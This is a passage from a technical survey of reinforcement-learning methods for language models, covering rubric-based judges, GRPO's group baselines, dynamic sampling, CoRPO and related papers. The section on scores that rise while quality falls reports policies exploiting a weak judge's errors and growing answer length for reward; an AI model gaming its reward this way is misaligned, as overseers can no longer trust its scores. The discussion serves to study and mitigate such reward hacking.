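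Judgments on yes-or-no criteria are more consistent. Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same answers repeatedly against the same rubrics, and two verdicts on the same criterion agreed about 95% of the time. But when two answers had different total scores, their order stayed the same in only 78% of medical pairs, 71% of science pairs and 64% of pairs from a second science dataset.

A rough calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the verdicts vary independently. With 95% agreement per criterion, all ten verdicts on an answer repeat only about 60% of the time. A single changed verdict moves the score by 0.1, enough to erase the gap between two answers that differ on one criterion. The typical error is about 0.05 for one answer's score but less than 0.02 for the average of eight. Random noise of this kind therefore distorts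 comparisons within a group more than it distorts the group's average, which centring removes.

A judge's consistent errors don't average out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and wrongly denied 6.8%, which inflates an unweighted score by 3.5 points. On science, it wrongly credited 19.8% and wrongly denied 4.4%, inflating the score by 15.4 points. Its scores therefore have a different baseline in each field. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge, inflated scores by only 1.6 points in medicine and 3.1 in science.

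### Scores that rise while quality falls

These figures are for judges scoring an untrained policy. Training shifts the policy toward whatever the judge rewards, which can change what a score means. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in one pair of runs and GPT-OSS-120B in the other. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts, using the same rubrics and formula as the training judge, so any gap between the two scores comes from the judges.

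With the weak judge, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score leveled off. The researchers then examined the criteria on which the policy had gained credit since the previous measurement, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. The wrong share of new credits, by weight, rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained in medicine with the weak judge, showed the same pattern as the smaller one.

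The weak judge repeatedly gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them, treated implied claims as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the required claim. Scores on HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel graded, confirmed the loss of quality. The weak-judge policy peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the strong-judge policy kept its gains.

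A better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric, though. After medical training with the strong judge, frontier models that were given the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same models preferred the original on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the mix of criteria in the rubrics caused this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that punish errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence that this imbalance caused the results is correlational, since the study didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics.

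Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence with a different policy. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. During training, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 regularly graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard. Sonnet's score for these answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. The reward on the training rubrics ended up near 98%.

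The gap's growth matters more here than its size. If GPT-4o-mini were generous by a fixed amount, its scores would still be comparable throughout training. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a fixed bias can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. The scale had drifted, or at least the relation between the two judges had, since Sonnet's errors may also depend on the policy. Their remedy deliberately varies the scale by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at every step, so that no shortcut reliably raises the score. The same criteria are removed for all answers to a prompt. In late training this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 7 points on a science benchmark, although the score still declined after its peak.

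### When errors cancel and when they don't

An uneven scale doesn't always harm training. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out which errors matter. They train a coding agent on attempts that stop after 40 steps, before the program is finished. A judge scores the unfinished work with a rubric, and this score s stands in for V, the probability that the attempt would eventually succeed.

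Ideally s would equal V. An update based on centred scores only needs s = V + b, where b is any number shared by all attempts in the group, because centring removes b. A rubric that is equally lenient to every attempt at one task and equally harsh to every attempt at another meets this condition.

Getting the order right within each group is a weaker requirement, and for training it's too weak. Yao and colleagues rewrite the centred update as a sum over pairs of attempts:

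update ∝ sum over pairs of (sᵢ − sⱼ) × (gᵢ − gⱼ)

where gᵢ is the change in the model's parameters that makes attempt i more likely. A correct ranking gives every factor (sᵢ − sⱼ) the right sign. But the sizes of the factors decide how the pairs balance against each other, so distorted gaps can turn the total in a different direction even when the judge ranks every pair correctly.

Some distortion is tolerable if it varies from group to group. Yao and colleagues require the difference between the update from s and the update from V to average to zero over groups. If it does, and its typical size is bounded, the error in a batch of B independent groups shrinks in proportion to 1/√B. Their batches hold 16 groups of eight attempts, which would cut the error to a quarter of a single group's. An error in the same direction in every group doesn't shrink as the batch grows.

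Suppose a judge adds 0.05 to the score of the longest answer in each group. The bonus rarely changes the ranking, so a test of pairwise accuracy would barely detect it. But every group pushes the policy slightly toward longer answers, and the effect adds up over thousands of steps. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues seem to show this kind of error, with medical answers growing to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. Rubrics that mostly reward extra content favor additions on nearly every prompt.

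Training can also work when pairwise accuracy is mediocre. In the coding experiments, the rubric and the final tests agreed on the better attempt in only 60.9% of about 22,000 pairs. The agent trained with the rubric still solved 51.6% of its test tasks, slightly more than the 49.7% solved by an agent trained on complete attempts with real test results. A plausible explanation is that the rubric's errors satisfied the zero-average condition, but the experiments don't show whether they did.

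### How much absolute information there is to lose

Most of the variation in rubric scores lies between prompts. When Yazdani and colleagues drew groups of eight answers, differences within the groups made up 15.7% of the total variance in medicine and 17.6% in science. The rest came from differences between prompts, which centring removes. Patel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the overall grades from 1 to 10, where the average grade depended more on the prompt than on the particular answer.

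Not all of that is lost information about quality. A prompt's average can be low because the policy answers it badly, the rubric is demanding, or the judge is strict in that field, and neither measurement separates these causes. An average near zero still shows that the answers lack nearly everything the rubric's author asked for. But a difference between 0.6 on one prompt and 0.7 on another shows very little, and comparing scores from early and late training is unreliable unless a second judge has checked for drift.

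Standardizing within each prompt discards more information when the reward is a correctness check, because its scores have a more consistent meaning across prompts. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers rule-based checkers accept on math problems are right, so a 1 means nearly the same thing on an easy problem as on a hard one. A 0 is less certain, because the same checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers, but eight zeros in a row on a well-formatted math problem are still good evidence that the policy can't yet solve it reliably.

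## What is lost when the group's average is subtracted?

Subtracting the group's average removes every difference between prompts, which is where most of the variation in rubric scores lies. For the usual goal of maximizing expected reward, nothing is lost on average. The drawbacks come from using small groups, and the most visible is that the policy learns nothing from a group whose scores are identical, whether the answers were all right or all wrong.

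### Why a constant drops out

In this example, a policy can give only two answers to a prompt, one right and one wrong, and has a single parameter θ, the log-odds of the right answer. If the right answer has probability p, the slope of its log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p, and the slope for the wrong answer is −p. At p = 0.5, these are +0.5 and −0.5. Each update is the sampled answer's slope times its reward. The table compares three versions of the reward that differ only by an added constant.

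| Reward for right / wrong | Update if right | Update if wrong | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 5 | +3.00 | −2.50 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 1 / 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| +0.5 / −0.5 (centred) | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The average update is 0.25 in every row, which is exactly how fast the pass rate rises with θ. Only the noise changes.

The same holds for any policy and any number of answers, because a baseline b changes the expected update only by b times the average of ∇ log π, and that average is zero:

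Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers. A policy can't make all its answers more likely at once, so giving every answer the same bonus doesn't change the policy's update on average.

Subtracting b from every reward leaves the best policy the same even when there is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, because it lowers every policy's expected reward by exactly b and doesn't change the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* likewise shows that a constant for each prompt cancels in the best policy. Ge and colleagues leave the penalty out, citing findings that training with verifiable rewards works better without it, so in their case only the expected reward matters.

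### An objective that never used the level

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the plain policy gradient maximizes the pass rate averaged over all questions. A gain of a given size therefore counts equally whatever the question's current pass rate, so raising one from 0.10 to 0.11 counts as much as raising another from 0.90 to 0.91.

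A training objective could use the level of each question's pass rate, p. If training maximized the average of log p instead of the average of p, the gradient for each question would be ∇p / p, so a small gain in pass rate would count ten times as much at p = 0.1 but only about 1.1 times as much at p = 0.9. Davis and Recht show that averaging the gradients of the correct answers and ignoring the rest comes close to this objective. They see no reason to prefer such a transformation to the plain pass rate.

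Subtracting the group's average discards nothing needed to maximize the expected reward. Averaged over many groups, the combined updates from right and wrong answers follow the slope of the pass rate on both hard and easy prompts. Looking only at right answers can make centred advantages seem to favor hard prompts, because a right answer gets +0.875 when it is the only one in a group of eight, but +0.25 when six are right. However, each wrong answer gets −0.125 in the first group and −0.75 in the second, and making wrong answers less likely also raises the pass rate.

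### The answer inside its own average

The derivation requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer, and GRPO's group average does depend on it slightly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, work out the effect. The average of G rewards consists of G terms, each divided by G. For answer i, the rewards of the other answers are independent of what answer i turned out to be, so their terms contribute zero on average. The remaining term is rᵢ / G, and subtracting it removes a share 1/G of the signal:

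expected centred update = (1 − 1/G) × true gradient = (G − 1)/G × true gradient

The update has the correct direction, but it is 7/8 of its proper size with eight answers and half with two.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids the shrinkage by subtracting the average of only the other answers' rewards. A single right answer among eight then gets 1 instead of 0.875. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) points out that a slightly higher learning rate has the same effect if every group has the same size. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says to expect only slightly cleaner runs from leave-one-out.

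The factor matters more when group sizes vary. In *Dr. Kernel*, the policy writes small programs for graphics processors and revises them over up to three turns using test results. Each task starts with 16 attempts, but some end early or reach the length limit. If only four remain at the third turn, the factor there is 3/4, compared with 15/16 at the first, so subtracting the average weakens the training signal more at later turns. Leave-one-out removes this imbalance. Liu and colleagues also argue that it helps rare successes, which otherwise raise the average subtracted from their own rewards. However, the factor is the same for every answer in a group, so it doesn't disadvantage rare successes relative to common ones when groups are the same size.

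### What the average buys

Developers subtract the average reward to reduce noise, as the standard deviations in the two-answer example show. With rewards of 6 and 5, the noise in a single update is 11 times as large as the signal. Averaging eight samples reduces the noise from 2.75 to 0.97, which is still almost four times the signal. Subtracting the average reward of 5.5 removes the noise.

Centring removes the variation completely only at p = 0.5. At p = 0.75, centring rewards of 1 and 0 in the same example doubles the standard deviation, from 0.11 to 0.22, because the rarer wrong answer now has a slope three times as steep as the right one. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that for large groups no other baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a smaller error, but they have to assume that the size of an answer's gradient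 is unrelated to its reward, which is not true of the two-answer policy.

Zhou and colleagues tested the result on three versions of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, using 500 arithmetic questions. They measured the gradient's error with no baseline, with the group's average as the baseline, and with the true average reward, which a real training run wouldn't know. The error was largest with no baseline for every version and every group size from 4 to 64. With eight answers per group, the error using the group's average was already close to the error using the true average, and with 32 or 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable.

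The remaining gap comes from noise in the group's average. If the pass rate is 0.5, the average of four scores has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the average of eight has one of 0.18. Zhou and colleagues split the squared error on a given prompt into two parts. The first is proportional to 1/G, where G is the group size, and would exist even if the true average were known. The second is of order 1/G² and comes from having to estimate that average. Doubling the group therefore halves the first part and cuts the second to about a quarter.

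When the number of answers per step is fixed, though, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Under this constraint, Zhou and colleagues derive a best group size of √(c₃/c₁), where c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts and c₃ measures the noise from estimating the average. In their runs on school-level word problems, with 1,024 answers per step, 32 answers per prompt did best at most checkpoints, but the differences between group sizes were mostly within the statistical error. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) addresses how to estimate c₃/c₁ in practice.

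Another way to get a steadier baseline is to borrow information from other prompts. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, use

b = (1 − λ) × average of the prompt's other answers + λ × average over the other prompts

In a large batch, the best λ is close to v / (v + s), where v is the typical noise in a group's average and s is the variance of the true averages across prompts. Suppose pass rates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then λ is about 0.37 for groups of four and about 0.1 for groups of 16. If all four answers to a prompt fail, each gets a baseline just under 0.2 instead of 0, so its advantage is slightly negative. The expected update remains exact because the baseline never includes the answer's own reward.

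Compared with leave-one-out, this mixture lowered gradient variance by 11% to 67% in four experiments. The effect on accuracy was smaller. In a comparison of six baselines on school-level math, averaged over five runs, the mixture reached 57.3% with four answers per prompt, against 56.5% for the next best, and 58.9% with eight, against 58.3%.

### Groups that say nothing

Suppose all eight answers to one prompt are right and all eight answers to another are wrong. The groups' average rewards are 1 and 0, as far apart as the fixed scale allows. After centring, all 16 advantages are zero, so neither group affects the policy.

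For a pass rate p, the probability of such a silent group is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | Silent groups, 8 answers | Silent groups, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

This is consistent with the derivation because the average update over all groups, including those that give no update, still has the right direction. At a pass rate of 1%, the whole signal comes from the 8% of groups that contain a success. Raw rewards wouldn't help with the all-wrong group either, since multiplying a gradient by a reward of 0 gives no update. In the all-right group, they would raise the probability of all eight answers, but most of that update is the kind of noise that centring is meant to remove.

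*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that in small groups that contain both right and wrong answers, the computed advantages tend to be too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. At a pass rate of 1%, a mixed group of eight has an average reward of at least 0.125, so a wrong answer in it gets an advantage of −0.125 or less, although its true advantage is −0.01. If we also count the groups where every answer gets the same reward, and so an advantage of zero, the average computed advantage is 7/8 of the true one.

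Centring does lose information about where to spend effort. Eight correct answers suggest that the policy has mastered a prompt, while eight wrong ones suggest that it needs more attempts or an easier version. Both groups get zero advantages, so the advantages don't distinguish them, and generating such groups can waste a lot of computation. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs in which the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% in the later stages. It addresses this by ranking answers that have the same correctness score and adding a small bonus for rank. This gives uniform groups a training signal, but the signal comes from a new comparison within the group, and in an all-wrong group it rewards the least bad answer.

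### Replacing the silent groups

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards silent groups and samples new prompts in their place. Its developers had noticed that the number of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training. Each batch nominally had the same size, but fewer and fewer prompts contributed to the update, which made it smaller and noisier. Their method, dynamic sampling, works as follows:

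1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a program checks them.
2. The system drops every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong.
3. It keeps sampling further prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups, and only then updates the policy.

If 40% of groups are mixed, filling DAPO's batch of 512 prompts takes about 1,280 groups, or some 20,000 answers. In DAPO's experiments, training still reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates. Much of the generation time is spent waiting for the few longest answers, so the extra prompts increase it less than proportionally.

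Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes that DAPO's developers made to GRPO. Together, the changes raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 30% to 50%, and dynamic sampling brought the largest single gain, from 42% to 50%. The changes were added one after another, so part of this gain may depend on the earlier ones. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight, dynamic sampling improved the quantity that training optimizes but not accuracy on the task, and used much more computation. That paper attributes the result to the removal of correct answers from the comparison, which suggests that its version filtered individual answers, whereas DAPO keeps or drops whole groups. *What Broke & Why* recommends dynamic sampling only when the share of silent groups is rising on a task that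 the developer can't make easier.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO discards hard and easy prompts and concentrates training on a narrow range of medium difficulty. The resulting batches are imbalanced in this way, but the filter isn't the cause, because a group whose answers all get the same reward would have contributed zero anyway. Replacing such a group makes the average update larger without shifting it toward different prompts. Hard prompts need more answers, so *Reinforce-Ada* adapts the number of samples to each prompt. At a pass rate of 1%, 64 answers include at least one success 47% of the time, compared with 8% for eight answers.

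### Equal rubric scores

When every answer in a group gets the same rubric score, subtracting the average leaves zero, whatever that score was. Eight answers that each meet 95% of a rubric produce no update, just like eight that each meet 10%. Such ties are common in practice, even though they seem less likely on a graded scale than with a pass-or-fail check. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained Qwen3-8B to alternate between answering prompts and writing the rubrics for them, with a judge giving each answer one overall score. On 100 fixed prompts, between 27% and 32% of the groups had exactly equal scores at the checkpoints up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000.

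When answers get the same rubric score, they may be alike, or the rubric may not measure how they differ. You can't tell which from the scores alone, so the team's system, RACE, also compares the wording and meaning of the answers. If the answers are nearly the same, RACE skips the group. Otherwise, it saves the group as an example of a failed rubric and later uses it to train the rubric writer.

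RACE also uses the group's average score, which centring removes. It tracks the share of groups whose scores have a small spread and a high average. When that share stays high for long enough, RACE pauses policy training and works on the rubrics instead. Groups stuck at a low score don't trigger this switch, although their advantages are just as close to zero. RACE beat the strongest fixed-schedule version on all eight test tasks, but the comparison covers the whole system and doesn't isolate the contribution of the average score.

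## Can a wrong answer be reinforced because the others were worse?

With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong answer can't be reinforced. It scores 0, which is never above the group's average, so its advantage is negative or zero. A right answer's advantage is positive or zero. For such rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update on a prompt always points away from the group's wrong answers and toward its right ones, and that the standard deviation affects only the size of the update.

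This guarantee no longer holds when wrong answers can earn different scores. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its training runs. The policy had to judge two solutions to a Python problem. The first was correct, but the policy preferred the second and received a reward of −1, on a scale where every negative reward means a wrong verdict. The average reward in its group was −1.125. Subtracting this average gave the wrong verdict an advantage of −1 − (−1.125) = +0.125, which pushed the policy toward it.

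Seven answers at −1 and one at −2 would produce this average. All eight verdicts in such a group are wrong, yet the seven at −1 get a positive push. Dividing by the group's standard deviation of 0.33 would triple that push to +0.38.

### A floor under the baseline

CoRPO (Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization) changes one line of GRPO. Its baseline is

b = max(c, mean(r₁, …, r_G))

where c is the lowest reward that counts as correct. This produces two regimes. While the group's average is below c, the baseline stays at c, and every failed answer gets a negative advantage that grows with the size of the failure. With c = 0, the wrong verdicts in the example get −1 and −2 instead of +0.125 and −0.875. Garg and colleagues call this the correctness-seeking regime. Once the average reaches c, the quality-seeking regime begins. The baseline is then the group's average, as in GRPO, and right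 answers compete with each other.

The protection covers only wrong answers. Suppose four answers score 1, three score 0.5 and one scores −1. The average is 0.56, so a right answer that scores 0.5 gets an advantage of −0.06 under both CoRPO and GRPO.

Garg and colleagues' second reason for raising the baseline is that a small group's average falls below the policy's true average about half the time, which makes every advantage in that group too high. To measure this, they sampled 128 answers to each of 80 training tasks, treated each task's average as the true one, and repeatedly drew groups of eight. CoRPO's baseline was never too low on medium and hard tasks. But on hard tasks the threshold lies above the true average, so CoRPO avoids overestimates by underestimating every advantage. The researchers accept this because they think inflated advantages make a policy settle too early on a few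 solutions.

### An experiment with pairs of solutions

To compare the two baselines, Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a judge. Nearly every training item had a question and two solutions that Qwen3-8B had written earlier, one right and one wrong. The policy rated each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the difference between its ratings determined the reward:

| Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rates the right solution higher by 3 or 4 | 1 |
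| Rates the right solution higher by 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| Rates both equally, or the wrong one higher by 1 or 2 | −1 |
| Rates the wrong solution higher by 3 or 4 | −2 |

The threshold was 0. In one early batch of GRPO training, which the researchers describe as representative, 18% of the answers were wrong but had a positive advantage, so the problem isn't rare under this reward.

They trained one pair of models on 4,890 coding items and another on 3,507 math items, and tested each model on both subjects. The table shows accuracy averaged over 16 samples per question.

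| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Math | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Math | Math | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Math | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did worse on the subject it was trained on and slightly better on the other one. Garg and colleagues conclude that it learns more transferable reasoning, but the evidence for this is weak. The best result is a gain of 1.5 points on 157 math questions, and its table has no error bars. That gain would exceed two standard errors only if the per-question difference between the two models had a standard deviation below about 0.09. If a question counts as solved when any of the 16 verdicts is right, CoRPO leads by 90.1% to 88.8%, a difference of two questions. For the models trained on math, the gain on coding pairs is 0.2 points, and both models score below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably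 because ties count as wrong.

The task also suits a method that learns from penalties unusually well. A verdict is a choice between two solutions, so when the policy becomes less likely to pick the wrong one, most of the lost probability has to go to the right one. In a proof or a program, making one mistake less likely can just as easily make another more likely.

### What a threshold does to the average update

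A fixed baseline does not affect the average update, as shown in the previous section. This seems hard to reconcile with CoRPO's guarantee that a wrong answer is never reinforced. An example with three kinds of answers shows what that guarantee covers. The policy has a separate parameter for each kind, and the last column gives the average change in probability per unit of step size, for small steps.

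| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage with baseline −1.1 (the average) | Advantage with baseline 0 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.10 | 1 | +2.1 | +1 | +0.023 |
| Mildly wrong | 0.60 | −1 | +0.1 | −1 | +0.050 |
| Badly wrong | 0.30 | −2 | −0.9 | −2 | −0.074 |

With the threshold as the baseline, the mildly wrong answer has an advantage of −1 whenever it is sampled, yet on average it still gains twice as much probability as the right answer. The badly wrong answers have an advantage of −2, and much of the probability they lose goes to the mildly wrong one. A rule about the sign of each advantage therefore doesn't stop training from favoring the milder failure, because any policy gradient that follows this reward will favor −1 over −2.

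CoRPO's baseline is the larger of c and the group's average reward, so it depends slightly on the answer being evaluated. In a group of eight, raising one answer's reward by 1 raises the average by 1/8 and the baseline by at most 1/8. Averaged over many groups, CoRPO's update is therefore the plain policy gradient for a reward with the same ranking of answers and gaps at most an eighth smaller. GRPO with centring shrinks every gap by exactly an eighth. The two average updates are nearly the same, so any large benefit of CoRPO must come from something other than its average update.

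Clipping, which limits how far one update can move the probabilities, could be a cause in many training setups but not in this one. Garg and colleagues made a single update per batch, so the policy hadn't changed since it generated the answers, and clipping had no effect. The optimizer may contribute. Adam, for instance, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a noisier baseline shortens the effective step.

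Their data filter also affects CoRPO's updates. Like DAPO's, it discards groups whose rewards are all equal. GRPO loses no training signal from this because it gives every answer in such a group an advantage of zero, but under CoRPO, eight answers at −1 would each get an advantage of −1. If a policy almost always scores −1 on a prompt and very rarely scores 1, discarding the uniform groups removes about half of CoRPO's average update on that prompt. This could help explain CoRPO's slow start on hard coding pairs. Halfway through training, it had solved 75.6% of them within 16 tries, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, the figures were 80.9% and 81.7%.

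### Why the same average can lead to a different policy

The remaining candidate is the randomness of small samples. Each update changes which answers the policy samples next. A low baseline reinforces a mediocre answer that happens to come up early, making it likely to come up again, while a high baseline discourages that answer and the policy tries something else. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) separates this effect from ordinary noise by comparing two baselines, one slightly above and one slightly below the baseline with the lowest variance. Both give equally noisy gradients, but the policies develop differently, and those trained with the higher baseline commit to an answer more slowly. For a related algorithm, the natural policy gradient, the lowest-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy where some larger baselines guarantee an optimal one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy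 Gradient Optimization* (2023) also attributes the benefit of baselines more to restraining aggressive updates than to reducing variance.

This is probably the best case for CoRPO. Early in its training, about 70% of the samples used the threshold as their baseline, and positive advantages contributed about 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones. The two contributions were about equal throughout training under GRPO.

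But learning mostly from failures has risks too. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems with rewards of 0 and 1. Variants that gave failures more weight than successes learned quickly at first, but their answers later became less diverse. In the 7-billion-parameter model, up to 90% of the total weight change was in the output layer, mostly along a single direction. Later, the variants also did worse on math competitions, which weren't part of the training. This is the opposite of the transfer that Garg and colleagues report. Decugis and colleagues list CoRPO among the methods that treat successes and failures unequally, but their own variants multiply the penalties, whereas CoRPO shifts all the advantages in a group by the same amount. Their result is a reason to test CoRPO on longer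 runs and harder transfer tasks, but it doesn't refute the method.

The invariance argument also assumes that the current policy wrote the answers. If an older copy wrote them, the average of ∇log π is no longer zero, and the baseline affects the policy that training produces. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) trained Llama 8B on math problems with rewards of 1 and −1, using answers from a copy of the model refreshed only every 250 steps. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was the group's average reward. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable, and raising it above the average made runs collapse sooner.

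CoRPO's baseline is never below the group's average, and in the Python example it is 1.125 above it. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for concern. Suppose training uses an older policy's answers and penalizes drift from a reference model, but doesn't reweight whole answers to correct for their source. The update then leaves the best policy unchanged only if the baseline equals the average penalized reward. A higher baseline would push the policy away from that optimum. Strictly on-policy training avoids the problem, but according to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), practical systems inevitably have some mismatch between the policy that writes the answers and the policy being trained.

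### Is the least bad answer worth reinforcing?

Garg and colleagues hold as a principle that a failed answer should never be reinforced. Their own reward, though, gives −2 for a confident mistake and −1 for a tie or a hesitant mistake. A policy that moves from −2 to −1 has become less sure of its wrong verdicts, which is arguably progress. And when every answer in the group is wrong, the only information in the group about how to improve comes from comparing the failures.

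There is some evidence that this information helps. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) has a judge model grade the reasoning steps of wrong answers, so that an all-wrong group no longer gives eight equal scores. The paper proves that this speeds up learning in a simplified setting. In experiments with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the method raised average performance over nine reasoning benchmarks, mostly in the early and middle stages of training, when all-wrong groups are common. The gains were much smaller on some benchmarks than on others, depending on how informative the wrong answers were.

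Training can also use a failed answer without making it more likely. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, point out that pass-or-fail rewards penalize a slip in the last line as much as a hopeless approach. Their method shows the policy its own failed answer and asks for a corrected version. The reward depends only on whether the new version is right. A nearly correct answer is easier to fix, so it produces more successes to learn from. With this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 64.4% on six math benchmarks, compared with 61.1% for GRPO with 16 answers per prompt.

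Whether to reinforce the least bad answer depends on what partial credit measures. If it rewards steps that a correct answer also needs, reinforcing them makes a correct answer more likely. If it rewards features that don't bring an answer closer to being correct, such as length or tidy formatting, the policy can keep earning points without ever solving the problem. Reinforcing only answers that score above a threshold limits the damage in the second case but loses some of the benefit in the first.

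It also needs a score that separates right from wrong on every prompt. For pairs of solutions, 0 does this by construction. For other rewards, Garg and colleagues leave the choice open, but suggest a value near the score where a well-calibrated reward would separate right from wrong, and not far above the policy's average on medium tasks. Rubrics rarely have such a dividing score. In the blue-sky example, a weak answer and a very good one got the same score under different rubrics, so any fixed threshold would accept both or reject both.

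### Right answers with a negative advantage

The opposite problem appears when developers add other rewards to a correctness check. In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. A valid proof earns 1 and an invalid one −1. Two other rewards, each between −1 and 1, favor proofs that are short and proofs that avoid repetition, respectively. All three rewards have equal weight.

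Suppose the only valid proof among eight is long and repetitive, with a total of 1 − 0.9 − 0.6 = −0.5. The other seven are invalid but short, with totals of −1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.8. The group's average is 0.64, so the valid proof gets −1.14 and each invalid one gets +0.16. This can happen because the two style rewards together span 4 points, while validity spans 2. With small enough style weights, every valid proof would outscore every invalid one, but a verbose valid proof could still fall below the average if the other valid proofs were better written. This contradicts Yan and colleagues' statement that a valid proof gets a negative advantage only if valid proofs as a whole score below the group's average.

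In their remedy, the checker sets the sign of the advantage and the style score sets only its size. They first rescale the style score within the group to a value s between 0 and 1. A valid proof then gets +s, and an invalid one gets −(1 − s). This keeps the sign from flipping, but it can leave the group with no training signal. In the example, the valid proof has the worst style (s = 0) and the invalid ones have the best (s = 1), so all eight advantages are zero. The method uses this rule only while the pass rate on a prompt is low, and returns to ordinary group standardization above a set threshold.

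Yan and colleagues tested the rule on Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and averaged ten runs per method. MiniF2F has 244 competition problems, and PutnamBench has 644 harder, university-level ones.

| Training | MiniF2F solved | Average length on MiniF2F, in tokens | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, validity only | 84.8% | 9,641 | 27 |
| GRPO, all three rewards added | 83.2% | 7,903 | 24 |
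| Sign from the checker, size from style | 85.3% | 9,008 | 31 |

Adding the style rewards lowered GRPO's score on MiniF2F by 1.6 points, or about four problems. Sign errors may be responsible, but if some theorems need long proofs, a reward that favors short ones could lower accuracy even without sign errors. The comparison with the last row is less direct because each method used the mix of training problems that suited it best, with 30% hard problems for the new rule and 20% for both versions of GRPO. The new rule also learns from groups in which every proof is invalid, while GRPO with validity alone learns nothing from them.

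## What changes when scores are divided by the group's standard deviation?

Unlike centring, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change the direction of the average update. Progress on some prompts then counts for more than the same progress on others, and training no longer maximizes the average pass rate. With rewards of 0 and 1, the size of this effect depends only on the pass rates and the group size.

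### The weight on each prompt

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and the group is so large that its average and standard deviation match their true values. The reward for a right answer is then 1 − p above the average, and the reward for a wrong one is p below it. The standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it gives advantages of √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one.

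Centring leaves a gap of 1 between the scores of a correct and an incorrect answer. Dividing by the standard deviation widens that gap to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's pass rate. The average update, which was the gradient ∇p, is multiplied by the same factor, so this factor is the prompt's weight.

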